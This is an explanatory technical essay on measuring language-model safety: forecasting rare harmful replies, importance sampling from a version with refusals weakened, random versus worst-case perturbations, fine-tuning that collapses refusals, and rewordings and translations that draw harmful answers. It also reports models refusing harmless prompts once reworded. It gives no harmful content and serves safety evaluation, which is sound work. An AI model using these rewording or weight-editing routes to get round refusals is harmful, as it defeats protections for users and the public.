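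The other is redundancy, where three teams write the same program separately and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Multiplying the miss rate of a chatbot's refusals by that of its output filter relies on the same assumption, but a strangely worded prompt may well get past both.

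Testing directly for joint failures brings back the original problem. Suppose each of two versions fails once every 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose the true rate is once in ten million. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would take 1.3 years to reach one expected failure at the same reliability target. Chat models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, since a developer can run many copies in parallel and three million tests are feasible. But chat models also receive far more inputs, and somebody has to judge every reply. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*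 notes that the safety standard IEC 61508-7 also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by probabilistic testing.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Recording each test as a pass or a failure loses information. A language model generates text by random sampling, so a prompt that it refused today may get a harmful answer on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a sampled reply shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Two prompts that both passed may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the first is much more worrying.

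Small probabilities also add up. If users send $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With 10,000 prompts at one in 10,000 each, this is 63%, although no single prompt is likely to succeed.

The forecast concerns the most dangerous prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds, so $Q(1{,}000)$ marks off the top 0.1%. In a deployment of $n$ prompts, the worst one should be somewhere near $Q(n)$. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score,

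$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out the small values. They then assume that, far enough into the tail, the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts scoring above $\psi$ satisfies

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

with $a$ negative. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend the line. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score expected at the top of $n$ prompts, $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

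On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. Suppose 1,000 test prompts give $Q(100) = 0.0001$ and $Q(1{,}000) = 0.001$.

| Number of prompts | −ln Q | Q | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | forecast |

The values in the second column shrink by a quarter each time. In this invented example, the model almost always refuses in testing, but the worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to get a harmful answer about once in 50 tries.

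Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, two of them without safety training. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, had a model write 100,000 prompts for each, and computed how likely each Claude model was to reply with one specific harmful sentence. They then used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest such probability in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value.

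Across all the combinations of sizes tested, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In most of these errors, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

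A model can give the same instructions in many different words, so checking for one specific sentence misses the other wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the reply. In cases where no evaluation prompt succeeded more than half the time but some later prompt did, the method correctly predicted that one would 75% of the time.

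### Measuring probabilities too small to see

Finding rare harmful replies by sampling takes many samples. If a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, a thousand samples will contain none about 90% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions.

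The correction is a standard technique called importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives reply $x$, let $q(x)$ be the same for the unsafe version, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. After drawing $k$ replies from the unsafe version, the estimate of the original model's elicitation probability is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

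Suppose the unsafe version gives 200 harmful replies in 1,000, and the original is 1/2,000 as likely to give each one. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply, so the original's estimated rate of harmful replies is $200/2{,}000/1{,}000$, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and partly removing it, which weakens refusals. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few replies with huge weights dominate the sum and the estimate becomes erratic. They therefore blend the two versions' word probabilities, or let the unsafe version write only the opening words, and choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

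Researchers tested five small open-weight models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B picked its most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Estimates from 1,000 samples of a model's unsafe version generally agreed with those from 10,000 samples of the original model. Overall, sampling from the unsafe version required 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling directly from the original.

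The agreement is good evidence for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded every request for which direct sampling had found no harmful reply from the comparison, and by the zero-failure bound, 10,000 samples with no harmful reply rule out only probabilities above 0.03%. Some of their estimates are far smaller, down to $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, and nobody has checked those directly. They could be much too low if the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the study didn't cover models that reason before answering.

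Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick anyone. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most dangerous rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They confirmed the general effect by sampling 100 replies per prompt. Phi-4 gave a harmful reply to 5% of the original requests and to 31% of the most dangerous rewordings.

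### Whether the tail continues in the same form

Every forecast beyond the tested range assumes that the most dangerous prompts in a large set follow the pattern of those in a small one. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family, whose tail gives their straight line. But the theory describes what happens as samples grow without limit, and doesn't establish whether the top ten of 1,000 prompts are already in the straight part. In their repeated-sampling experiment, many but not all of the curves looked straight in the tail.

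Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast is still uncertain, because ten scores determine the slope only to within about a third. In the invented example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 2.1%, but if the slope were up to a third steeper or shallower, it could be anywhere from about 0.9% to 4%.

The successful forecasts cover increases of up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, with test and deployment prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries requires "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as anyone has checked. Butler and Finelli's objection to extending reliability curves also applies here, because a model that fits where failures are common enough to count may be wrong where they are rarer.

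Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case on unseen prompts without assuming a shape for the tail. They put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in an evaluation set, measured the share $F(\tau)$ of that set with an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, and used $1 - F(\tau)^n$ as the chance that the worst of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$. The predictions were close, but the random split put rewordings of nearly every request on both sides, so they were tested on new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any $\tau$ above the highest value in the evaluation set, so it can't predict a prompt more dangerous than those already measured.

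The pattern could break if the users change or if an attacker learns from each refusal. It can also break with no change in the distribution of prompts, if a rare kind of prompt works by a different mechanism. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these, so the ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts and the forecast for 100,000 stays at 2.1%. But 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one with the phrase, and then the worst prompt succeeds 90% of the time. As with the Borwein integrals, the early results give no sign that the pattern will break. A tester would need about 150,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of drawing the phrase even once, which is more than the 100,000 prompts in the forecast.

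## Why random and one-at-a-time changes miss the worst case

Random tests can miss a rare phrase because few prompts contain it. They can also miss a failure very close to a tested input, because only a tiny share of possible changes point towards it.

### A random direction and the worst one

Suppose a system computes its safety score by multiplying each of $d$ input numbers, such as the brightness values in an image, by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

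$$h(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

The system fails when $h$ drops to zero. A change $\delta$ to the input moves the score by

$$w \cdot \delta = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the list of weights $w$. The worst change points directly against $w$, so $\cos\theta = -1$, and it causes failure at length $h/\lVert w \rVert$. A change in any other direction has to be $1/|\cos\theta|$ times as long, and if it raises the score it never causes failure at all.

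In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The squares of its cosines with the $d$ coordinate axes add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. All directions are equally likely, so the squared cosine with $w$ also averages $1/d$. The typical size of $\cos\theta$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a random change typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst one to have the same effect. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ brightness values, so the factor is about 55.

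| Length of the random change, as a multiple of the smallest failing change | Share of random changes that cause failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 70 million |
| 20 | 0.28% |
| 30 | 3.2% |
| 55 | 16% |
| 100 | 29% |

The share of random changes that cause a failure never reaches 50%, because half of all directions raise the score. At ten times the length of the smallest change that causes a failure, a tester would need more than 200 million random changes for a 95% chance of finding one failure.

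A modest amount of searching closes much of this gap. If the tester picks $m$ random directions and looks for the worst combination of them, the factor falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. For the small colour image, using 31 directions, or 1% of the dimensions, reduces it from 55 to 10. Trying the same 31 directions separately, forwards and backwards, would typically reduce it only to about 24.

Neural networks aren't linear, but the same rule can hold near a given input. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the factor stays close to $\sqrt{d/m}$ if the boundary between two labels is flat enough. The researchers then measured it on four image classifiers of the time. When $m$ is a hundredth of $d$, the rule predicts a factor of 10, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11.0.

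The evidence is weaker for a single random direction. The theorem requires lower curvature as $m$ shrinks, and the smallest $m$ measured was $d/100$. Even for a linear classifier with two labels, the proof only places the factor between about $0.3\sqrt{d}$ and $33\sqrt{d}$, with 90% confidence. For a network, the figure of 55 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examine why a failure lies so close to almost every image. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned more than 90% confidence to a class such as "cat". They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one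 class varied in about 10. The region that the network labels "cat" therefore extends in nearly every direction and passes close to almost any picture.

This fits the linear case, where the failing region beyond a flat boundary is also full-dimensional. The boundary can be very near, but most random steps run almost parallel to it.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attack better, and their regions lay farther from random noise. Even the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions per class. The findings about dimension and distance aren't independent, because the search stops as soon as the network is confident, so images from a fragile network stay close to the noise they started from and keep its many dimensions. The study is good evidence that failures are close, but it didn't compare random changes with worst-case ones.

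### Changing one thing at a time

Many testers vary one factor while holding the others fixed, because any change in the result then has an obvious cause. Suppose each of the 3,072 brightness values in the linear score can move by at most $\epsilon$, and all the weights have the same magnitude. Moving every value in its worst direction shifts the score 3,072 times as far as moving only one. The tester can work out this worst case by adding up the single effects, since the effect of one value doesn't depend on the others. If the factors interact, the single effects no longer add up to the joint effect.

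Control engineers have a small example of this, for which NASA slides cite a 1978 conference paper by John Doyle and a textbook by Skogestad and Postlethwaite. A satellite spins about one axis, and a controller damps its wobble about the other two, using one actuator for each. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the relative errors in the two actuators, so $e_1 = 0.1$ means the first pushes 10% harder than the controller commands.

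MathWorks' *Robust Controller for Spinning Satellite* gives the model as $\dot{x} = Ax + u$ with measurements $y = Cx$, where

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a \\ -a & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a \\ -a & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = 10.$$

The simplest controller feeds each measurement back with its sign reversed. With the actuator errors included, $u_1 = -(1+e_1)y_1$ and $u_2 = -(1+e_2)y_2$. Substituting these gives

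$$\dot{x}_1 = -(1+e_1)x_1 - a e_1 x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = a e_2 x_1 - (1+e_2)x_2.$$

The characteristic polynomial of this system, whose roots determine whether the wobble grows or dies out, is

$$s^2 + (2 + e_1 + e_2)s + 1 + e_1 + e_2 + (a^2+1)e_1 e_2.$$

The wobble dies out if the coefficient of $s$ and the constant term are both positive. If only the first actuator is wrong, $e_2 = 0$ and the polynomial factors into $(s+1)(s+1+e_1)$. The satellite is then stable for every error above −100%, so the first actuator could push a thousand times too hard. The same is true of the second actuator. Now let the errors be equal and opposite, with $e_1 = e$ and $e_2 = -e$. The constant term becomes

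$$1 - 101e^2,$$

which is positive only if $e$ is smaller than $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 10%.

The equations also show why single errors are harmless. With correct gains, the controller exactly cancels the coupling between $x_1$ and $x_2$. An error in the first actuator lets $x_2$ disturb $x_1$, but $x_1$ still has no effect on $x_2$. When both actuators are wrong, each state disturbs the other, and if the errors have opposite signs, this feedback reinforces the original disturbance. The strength of the feedback depends on the product $e_1 e_2$, which is zero in every one-at-a-time test.

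A tester could miss this failure even with the right combination of errors. With 10% errors, the wobble takes about 139 units of model time to double, so a short simulation would look stable. With 20% errors, it doubles in about 0.7 units.

One-at-a-time tests also cover a smaller share of the space as the number of factors grows. If each of ten factors ranges from −1 to 1, every such test lies within 1 of the centre, while the corners are 3.2 away. The ball of radius 1 that contains these tests fills only 0.25% of the volume.

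### Guarantees that don't survive combination

A similar problem arises when engineers combine two well-designed parts. A linear-quadratic regulator chooses control actions that minimise a weighted sum of the system's deviations and the effort used to correct them. It assumes that sensors report the system's complete state, and under that assumption the system is guaranteed to remain stable if the control gain falls to anything above half its design value. Real sensors are noisy and incomplete, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which is optimal for estimating the state from the measurements. The combination is called an LQG regulator.

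Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins the combination guarantees. The whole abstract reads: "There are none." He proved it with a system that has only two state variables and one control gain $m$, which should equal 1. Stability requires

$$1 + (1-m)\,f k > 0,$$

so $m$ must stay below $1 + 1/(fk)$. Here $f$ depends on how heavily the designer penalises deviations and $k$ on how much random disturbance the designer assumes. Both are always greater than 4, so the gain can never rise by as much as 6.25%. If both are 10, it can't rise by as much as 1%, and larger values make the margin as small as one likes.

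The filter calculates with the nominal gain, so it estimates the state incorrectly when the real gain differs. Varying that one gain would reveal the problem if the engineer tested the assembled controller. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each specific design.

### Testing combinations

We can look for interactions by changing several factors together. A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen values. For the satellite, this takes nine runs, with each of the two gains set 10% too low, correct or 10% too high. The table gives the polynomial's constant term, which must be positive.

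| | Second gain −10% | Second gain correct | Second gain +10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gain −10% | 1.81 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| First gain correct | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| First gain +10% | −0.01 | 1.10 | 2.21 |

One-at-a-time testing covers only the middle row and the middle column, where every run passes, so it misses the two of the four corners that fail. Raising both gains or lowering both would miss them too, so the tester also needs to try raising one while lowering the other. The choice of values also matters, because all nine runs would pass with errors of 9% instead of 10%.

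Full designs quickly become expensive, because $k$ factors with $v$ values each require $v^k$ tests. A *covering array* is a cheaper set of tests in which every combination of values appears for every pair of factors (or every three, in a stronger version). Four tests are enough for three two-valued factors in the burglary request:

| Test | Language | Tense | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | present | direct request |
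| 2 | English | past | scene in a novel |
| 3 | French | present | scene in a novel |
| 4 | French | past | direct request |

The four tests cover every combination of values in any two columns. But a model would still pass all four if it gave harmful instructions only when a request combined French, a scene from a novel and the past tense.

The savings grow with the number of factors. With five factors of four values each, there are 160 pairs of values and 640 triples.

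| Design | Tests | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 16 | 70 | 100 |
| Covering array for pairs | 16 | 160 | 160 |
| Covering array for triples | 64 | 160 | 640 |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 160 | 640 |

The covering array for pairs needs no more tests than one-at-a-time testing and covers more than twice as many pairs. But its failures are harder to diagnose, because several factors differ between any two tests. The tester can run a few extra tests around each failure to help find the cause.

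Covering arrays rest on the assumption that a small number of interacting factors cause most failures. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, make a related assumption but use it for prediction. Their program tests a classifier on single alterations and on pairs, then estimates its accuracy under three or more alterations without running those tests. With three alterations, such as blur, contrast and scale, at five strengths each plus "none", there are 216 combinations:

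- 1 with no alteration
- 15 with one alteration
- 75 with two
- 125 with all three

If the alterations acted independently, multiplying the scores under each one would predict the score under a combination. A classifier that scores 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate alterations would score $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 50.4\%$ under all three. Real alterations often interact, so Arif and colleagues instead use the results for single alterations and pairs to train a random forest, which predicts by averaging many decision trees.

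They checked its predictions against complete test results for four image tasks and one language task. According to their summary, the error in average accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60 to 80% fewer runs of the classifier. For individual combinations, over 90% of the errors were within 10 percentage points. But that figure includes the combinations used for training. If all the larger errors fell on the 125 triples, up to one in six of the real predictions could be off by more than 10 points. Where all three alterations were at strength 3 or more, the error in average accuracy reached 10.9 points on one task.

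This approach is useful for finding regions where a classifier does badly, but it can't establish a safety margin. Like tower robustness, the score it estimates is an average, which can hide inputs that always fail. A forest trained on single alterations and pairs also can't learn about a failure that requires three at once. Arif and colleagues acknowledge this and found that adding some tests of triples improved the predictions. They also exclude attacks that have no natural scale of strengths, such as pixel changes computed from a network's gradients.

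Combinations can also fall outside the perturbation set. Several mild alterations may together make an image unrecognisable, in which case a wrong label isn't a counterexample. Arif and colleagues suggest filtering by an automatic measure of image quality, but in their examples some images with worse scores were easier to recognise than others with better scores, so a person still has to check the failures. Even a complete design doesn't cover factors the tester didn't list or values between the chosen ones.

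### Random and worst-case changes to a model's weights

The gap between random and worst-case changes should be largest for a model's weights, because there are so many of them. If the linear rule applied to a model with seven billion weights, the gap would be a factor of about 84,000.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four open chat models in random directions and measured how often the models complied with 80 harmful requests. This attack success rate stayed near its original level for small changes, then rose abruptly. They called the safe region around the original weights a *safety basin*. They also defined a safety margin, 100 minus the attack success rate, and proposed a score called VISAGE, which averages this margin over changes of up to half the size of the weights. Three random directions were enough to give a stable average.

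But a stable average is weak evidence about the minimum. Peng and colleagues also retrained two of the models, LLaMA2 and Vicuna, on ten harmful examples. On a larger set of 520 requests, LLaMA2's attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 85.2% and Vicuna's from 2.5% to 89.2%. LLaMA2 had the higher VISAGE score (85 against 73) and ended up slightly safer, which Peng and colleagues take as support for using the score to predict the risk from retraining. Two models are too few to establish that, and both had stopped refusing most requests. Peng and colleagues also note that a random direction is almost perpendicular to the path that retraining takes, so the three directions in the score provide very little information about that path.

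Later work still uses random directions. *AsFT* (2025) includes them in its formal definition of the safety basin, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses VISAGE to argue that its repair method makes refusals more robust. Both papers use "safety" for a quantity that would not change if there were a short path out of the basin in a direction that wasn't sampled.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, looked for such a path. They compared random changes with worst-case changes of the same length, found by repeatedly adjusting the direction to do more damage. They tested three models with seven or eight billion weights, measuring refusals, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Scores stayed flat in random directions before collapsing, but in the worst directions they collapsed at the smallest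 step tested. The smallest harmful change could be much shorter than that step, so the experiment gives no estimate of the ratio between the distances to collapse in random and worst-case directions.

For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave refusals fully intact at a certain noise level. By the zero-failure calculation, 44 random directions without a failure would support that claim. The claim is compatible with the cliff they found, because the worst direction can be in the remaining 10%, or in a share too small for a random sample to detect.

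Retraining produced results between these extremes, depending on the data. Chen and colleagues took the direction in which each kind of retraining had moved Qwen's weights and rescaled it to the same length as the random changes. The direction from the developer's own further training behaved much like a random one, while training on a general set of instructions gave a narrower basin. Refusals collapsed quickly along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful examples, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, so a developer who checked only general abilities would have missed the problem.

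How strongly a wide basin supports a claim of robustness depends on which changes the claim covers. Rounding errors in a compressed model may be close enough to random for the basin to be relevant, though a tester should still check the compressed model directly. If anyone can download and retrain the model's weights, the perturbation set includes retraining on the ten harmful examples, and the basin's width in random directions isn't evidence of a safety margin.

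## Rewording prompts and changing judges in language-model safety tests

Anyone who can use a chat model can reword a prompt, while retraining the model requires access to its weights. There is no natural way to measure the distance between two sentences, so researchers write several versions of the same request and compare the replies.

### When two prompts ask for the same thing

A rewording is *meaning-preserving* if it asks for the same help as the original prompt, so that any reply that is unsafe for one is also unsafe for the other. A French translation of "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" is meaning-preserving. "How do burglars usually get into houses?" is a doubtful case, because a general remark about unlocked windows would answer it. A model whose safety changes under meaning-preserving rewordings has *surface-form sensitivity*.

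Automatically checking that a reworded prompt keeps the original meaning is hard. A program can count the characters that two prompts share, but adding "not" changes few characters and reverses the request. Human readers are slow, so researchers often have another language model compare the prompts, but it may miss the same shifts in meaning as the model that wrote the rewording.

An unnoticed change of meaning can bias the result either way. If rewording makes a harmful request harmless, the model can answer it safely and will look more robust than it is. But if the judge wrongly counts that answer as compliance with the original request, the model will look less robust than it is.

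*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts language models in the role of a manager who must choose between an option that meets a business goal but harms people and a safe option that misses the goal. Rewording the goal changed the share of safe choices by about 5 percentage points at most. Adding an instruction that stressed the goal's importance lowered some models' share by 10 points or more. The added instruction changes what the user is asking for, so the second result isn't evidence that the models are sensitive to wording alone.

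### 370 harmful requests in five forms

The most carefully controlled test of rewording comes from Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. (This is a different group from the one behind *SoundnessBench*.) They took 370 requests from two public collections, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing, and prepared each in five forms:

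- the original English
- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back again
- a Chinese translation
- a mixed version, with the noun phrases of the English sentence in Chinese
- an indirect version, which turns the request into a hypothetical question

Some earlier studies asked the tested model to do the translation. A model that translates badly, or refuses to translate, can then look safe for the wrong reason. Zhou and colleagues wrote every version in advance and sent the same text to all five models. They set the temperature to 0, so each model picked its most likely word at every step, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether each reply contained usable harmful content.

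The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful reply. The averages are calculated from the rates for the single forms, and the *union* counts every request that drew a harmful reply in at least one form.

| Model | Original form | Average of five forms | Worst single form | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
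| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 27.8 |

No form was the most dangerous for every model. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 7.6% to 13.5% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.9% to 7.8%. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four new forms with the original on each of the five models. Six of these 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and among those six, the rate rose only for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. The comparisons could miss moderate effects because they were likely to detect a difference only if at least 78% of the requests whose result changed had changed in the same direction.

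Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the 370 requests got a safe response in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. Among only the requests that were safe in their original form, the share was about 6% to 15%. The share of requests that got an unsafe response in at least one form was higher than the rate for the worst single form by 3.3 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini) to 12.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

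Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most often on the original English form of the requests. A developer who had measured the failure rates for all five forms and then tested only the worst one would have missed nearly half of the requests on which the model could fail.

### Average, worst form and union

Let $u_{ij}$ be 1 if request $i$ draws a harmful reply in form $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $N$ requests and $J$ forms, the three summaries are

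$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{NJ}\sum_{i,j} u_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst form} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_{ij}, \qquad \text{union} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j u_{ij}.$$

The worst-form rate is found by averaging over requests and then taking the maximum over forms, while the union takes the maximum first. Suppose a model is tested on four requests, each written in English, in French and as a scene from a novel, and it gives a harmful answer to a different request in each form. Every form has a failure rate of 25%, so the average and the worst form are both 25%. But three of the four requests fail in some form, so the union is 75%.

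The average estimates how often a user who picks one of the forms at random gets a harmful reply. The worst form is the rate if everyone uses the one form that gets the most harmful replies overall. The union is the share of requests for which someone who tries every form gets at least one harmful reply. Of the three, the union is the closest to a tested margin. The tested margin for a single request is its lowest slack over all the forms, and the union is the share of requests for which that margin is zero or below.

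The choice of summary statistic can change which model looks safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the third-lowest average in the table but the highest union. It fails less often in total than DeepSeek-V3, but its failures are spread over more requests.

The union can range from the worst form's rate, if every request that fails in another form also fails in that one, to the sum of all the rates, if no request fails in more than one form. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these limits are 14.9% and 50.8%. If failures in different forms were independent, the union would be about 42%. The measured union is 27.8%, so the failures overlap more than chance would predict but far from completely.

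Like the lowest slack found so far, the union can only get worse as the tester adds forms, so a union over five forms can't be compared with one over 20. On average across the models, one form found 53% of the requests in the five-form union, two found 73%, three 85% and four 93%. The curve reaches 100% at five forms only because nobody tested a sixth, so the 85% for three forms is not a share of all failures. The fifth form still added about 7%, and someone who optimises the wording to cause failure could find many more failures.

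### Whether rewording caused the new failures

Five forms give a model five chances to fail, so if its replies vary at random, the union would exceed the original rate even if the wording had no effect. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues sent the original form five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and counted new failures in the same way. The result is a *noise floor*, which is how often an outcome changes when the tester repeats the same test.

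Even at temperature 0, 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in wording. But none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe when repeated on either DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini, and by the zero-failure bound, the true rate is probably below about 1%. When the requests were reworded, 9.2% produced new failures on GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% on DeepSeek-V3. This is strong evidence that the rewording caused the new failures on those two models.

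The evidence is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap, because Zhou and colleagues didn't measure its noise floor. The model can reason at length before answering, so its decisions might vary more between repeats than those of the two models they did measure.

They also checked whether the rewordings had kept their meaning. Their judge accepted 92 to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions but only 82.4% of the indirect versions, some of which had turned a specific request into an abstract question. When they excluded the versions that failed this check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, and those of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 stayed the same. But the same judge scored both meaning and harmfulness, so a single weakness in the judge could affect both scores.

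Judging errors are a greater problem for the union than for a single rate, because a request enters the union if the judge mistakes even one of its five replies for harmful. A human annotator scored 185 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's $\kappa$ between the annotator and the judge, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.86. It was somewhat lower for replies to the Chinese and mixed versions (0.82 and 0.81) than to the English versions (0.92).

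GPT-4o also scored 250 of the replies and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them, but the rate is high largely because most of the replies were plainly safe. One judge called 21 replies unsafe and the other 19, and the agreement rate implies that only 14 replies were unsafe according to both. Some requests may therefore be in the union because of the choice of judge. Random errors are probably not the main cause, since Claude also scored the repeats of the original form and never changed a verdict from safe to unsafe. It could still make consistent mistakes on one language or form.

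The five forms are also less varied than they look, because the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions all came from the same machine-translation software, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. The indirect versions, which a language model wrote, added between 1.1 and 4.6 points of new failures on their own in the three models reported, so the software can't have caused all of the new failures. Zhou and colleagues call the models they tested frontier models, but these were no longer the newest.

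Rewording also led the models to refuse some harmless prompts. The researchers ran 250 harmless prompts through the same procedure, and each model answered some in their original form but refused them in another. The share ranged from 6% to 18%, depending on the model. The harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But the pattern fits a model that is near the threshold between answering and refusing on some prompts, where a small change in wording can change the result in either direction.

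### Larger and smaller effects in other studies

If undecided cases are the cause, results for ambiguous requests should change more often than results for plainly harmful ones. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 *dual-use* requests, each worded in five ways. Such requests could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as asking for help with diagnosing a security weakness. The models included GPT-5.4 and others newer than those in the previous study.

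On average, 53.24% of the requests got a safe reply in all five wordings, 21.39% got an unsafe reply in all five, and 25.37% got some of each. So 46.76% got an unsafe reply in at least one wording, and more than half of those also got a safe reply in another.

This looks like a much larger effect, but the models behind online interfaces ran at their default temperature, and the study reports no noise floor. Suppose a model gives an unsafe reply to a certain prompt 10% of the time, whatever the wording. The chance that five replies include both safe and unsafe ones is

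$$1 - 0.9^5 - 0.1^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Sending the identical prompt five times would produce just as many mixed results, so some of the 25.37% is probably due to random sampling. Measuring how much would require repeating the prompts unchanged.

Replies to dual-use requests are also harder to judge. On a harm scale from 0 to 3, the automatic judge's scores for these replies differed from human ratings by 0.78 on average, and human raters differed from one another by 0.56. Uppaal and colleagues had people check the prompts' naturalness and purpose, but they don't list a check that the paraphrases were equivalent.

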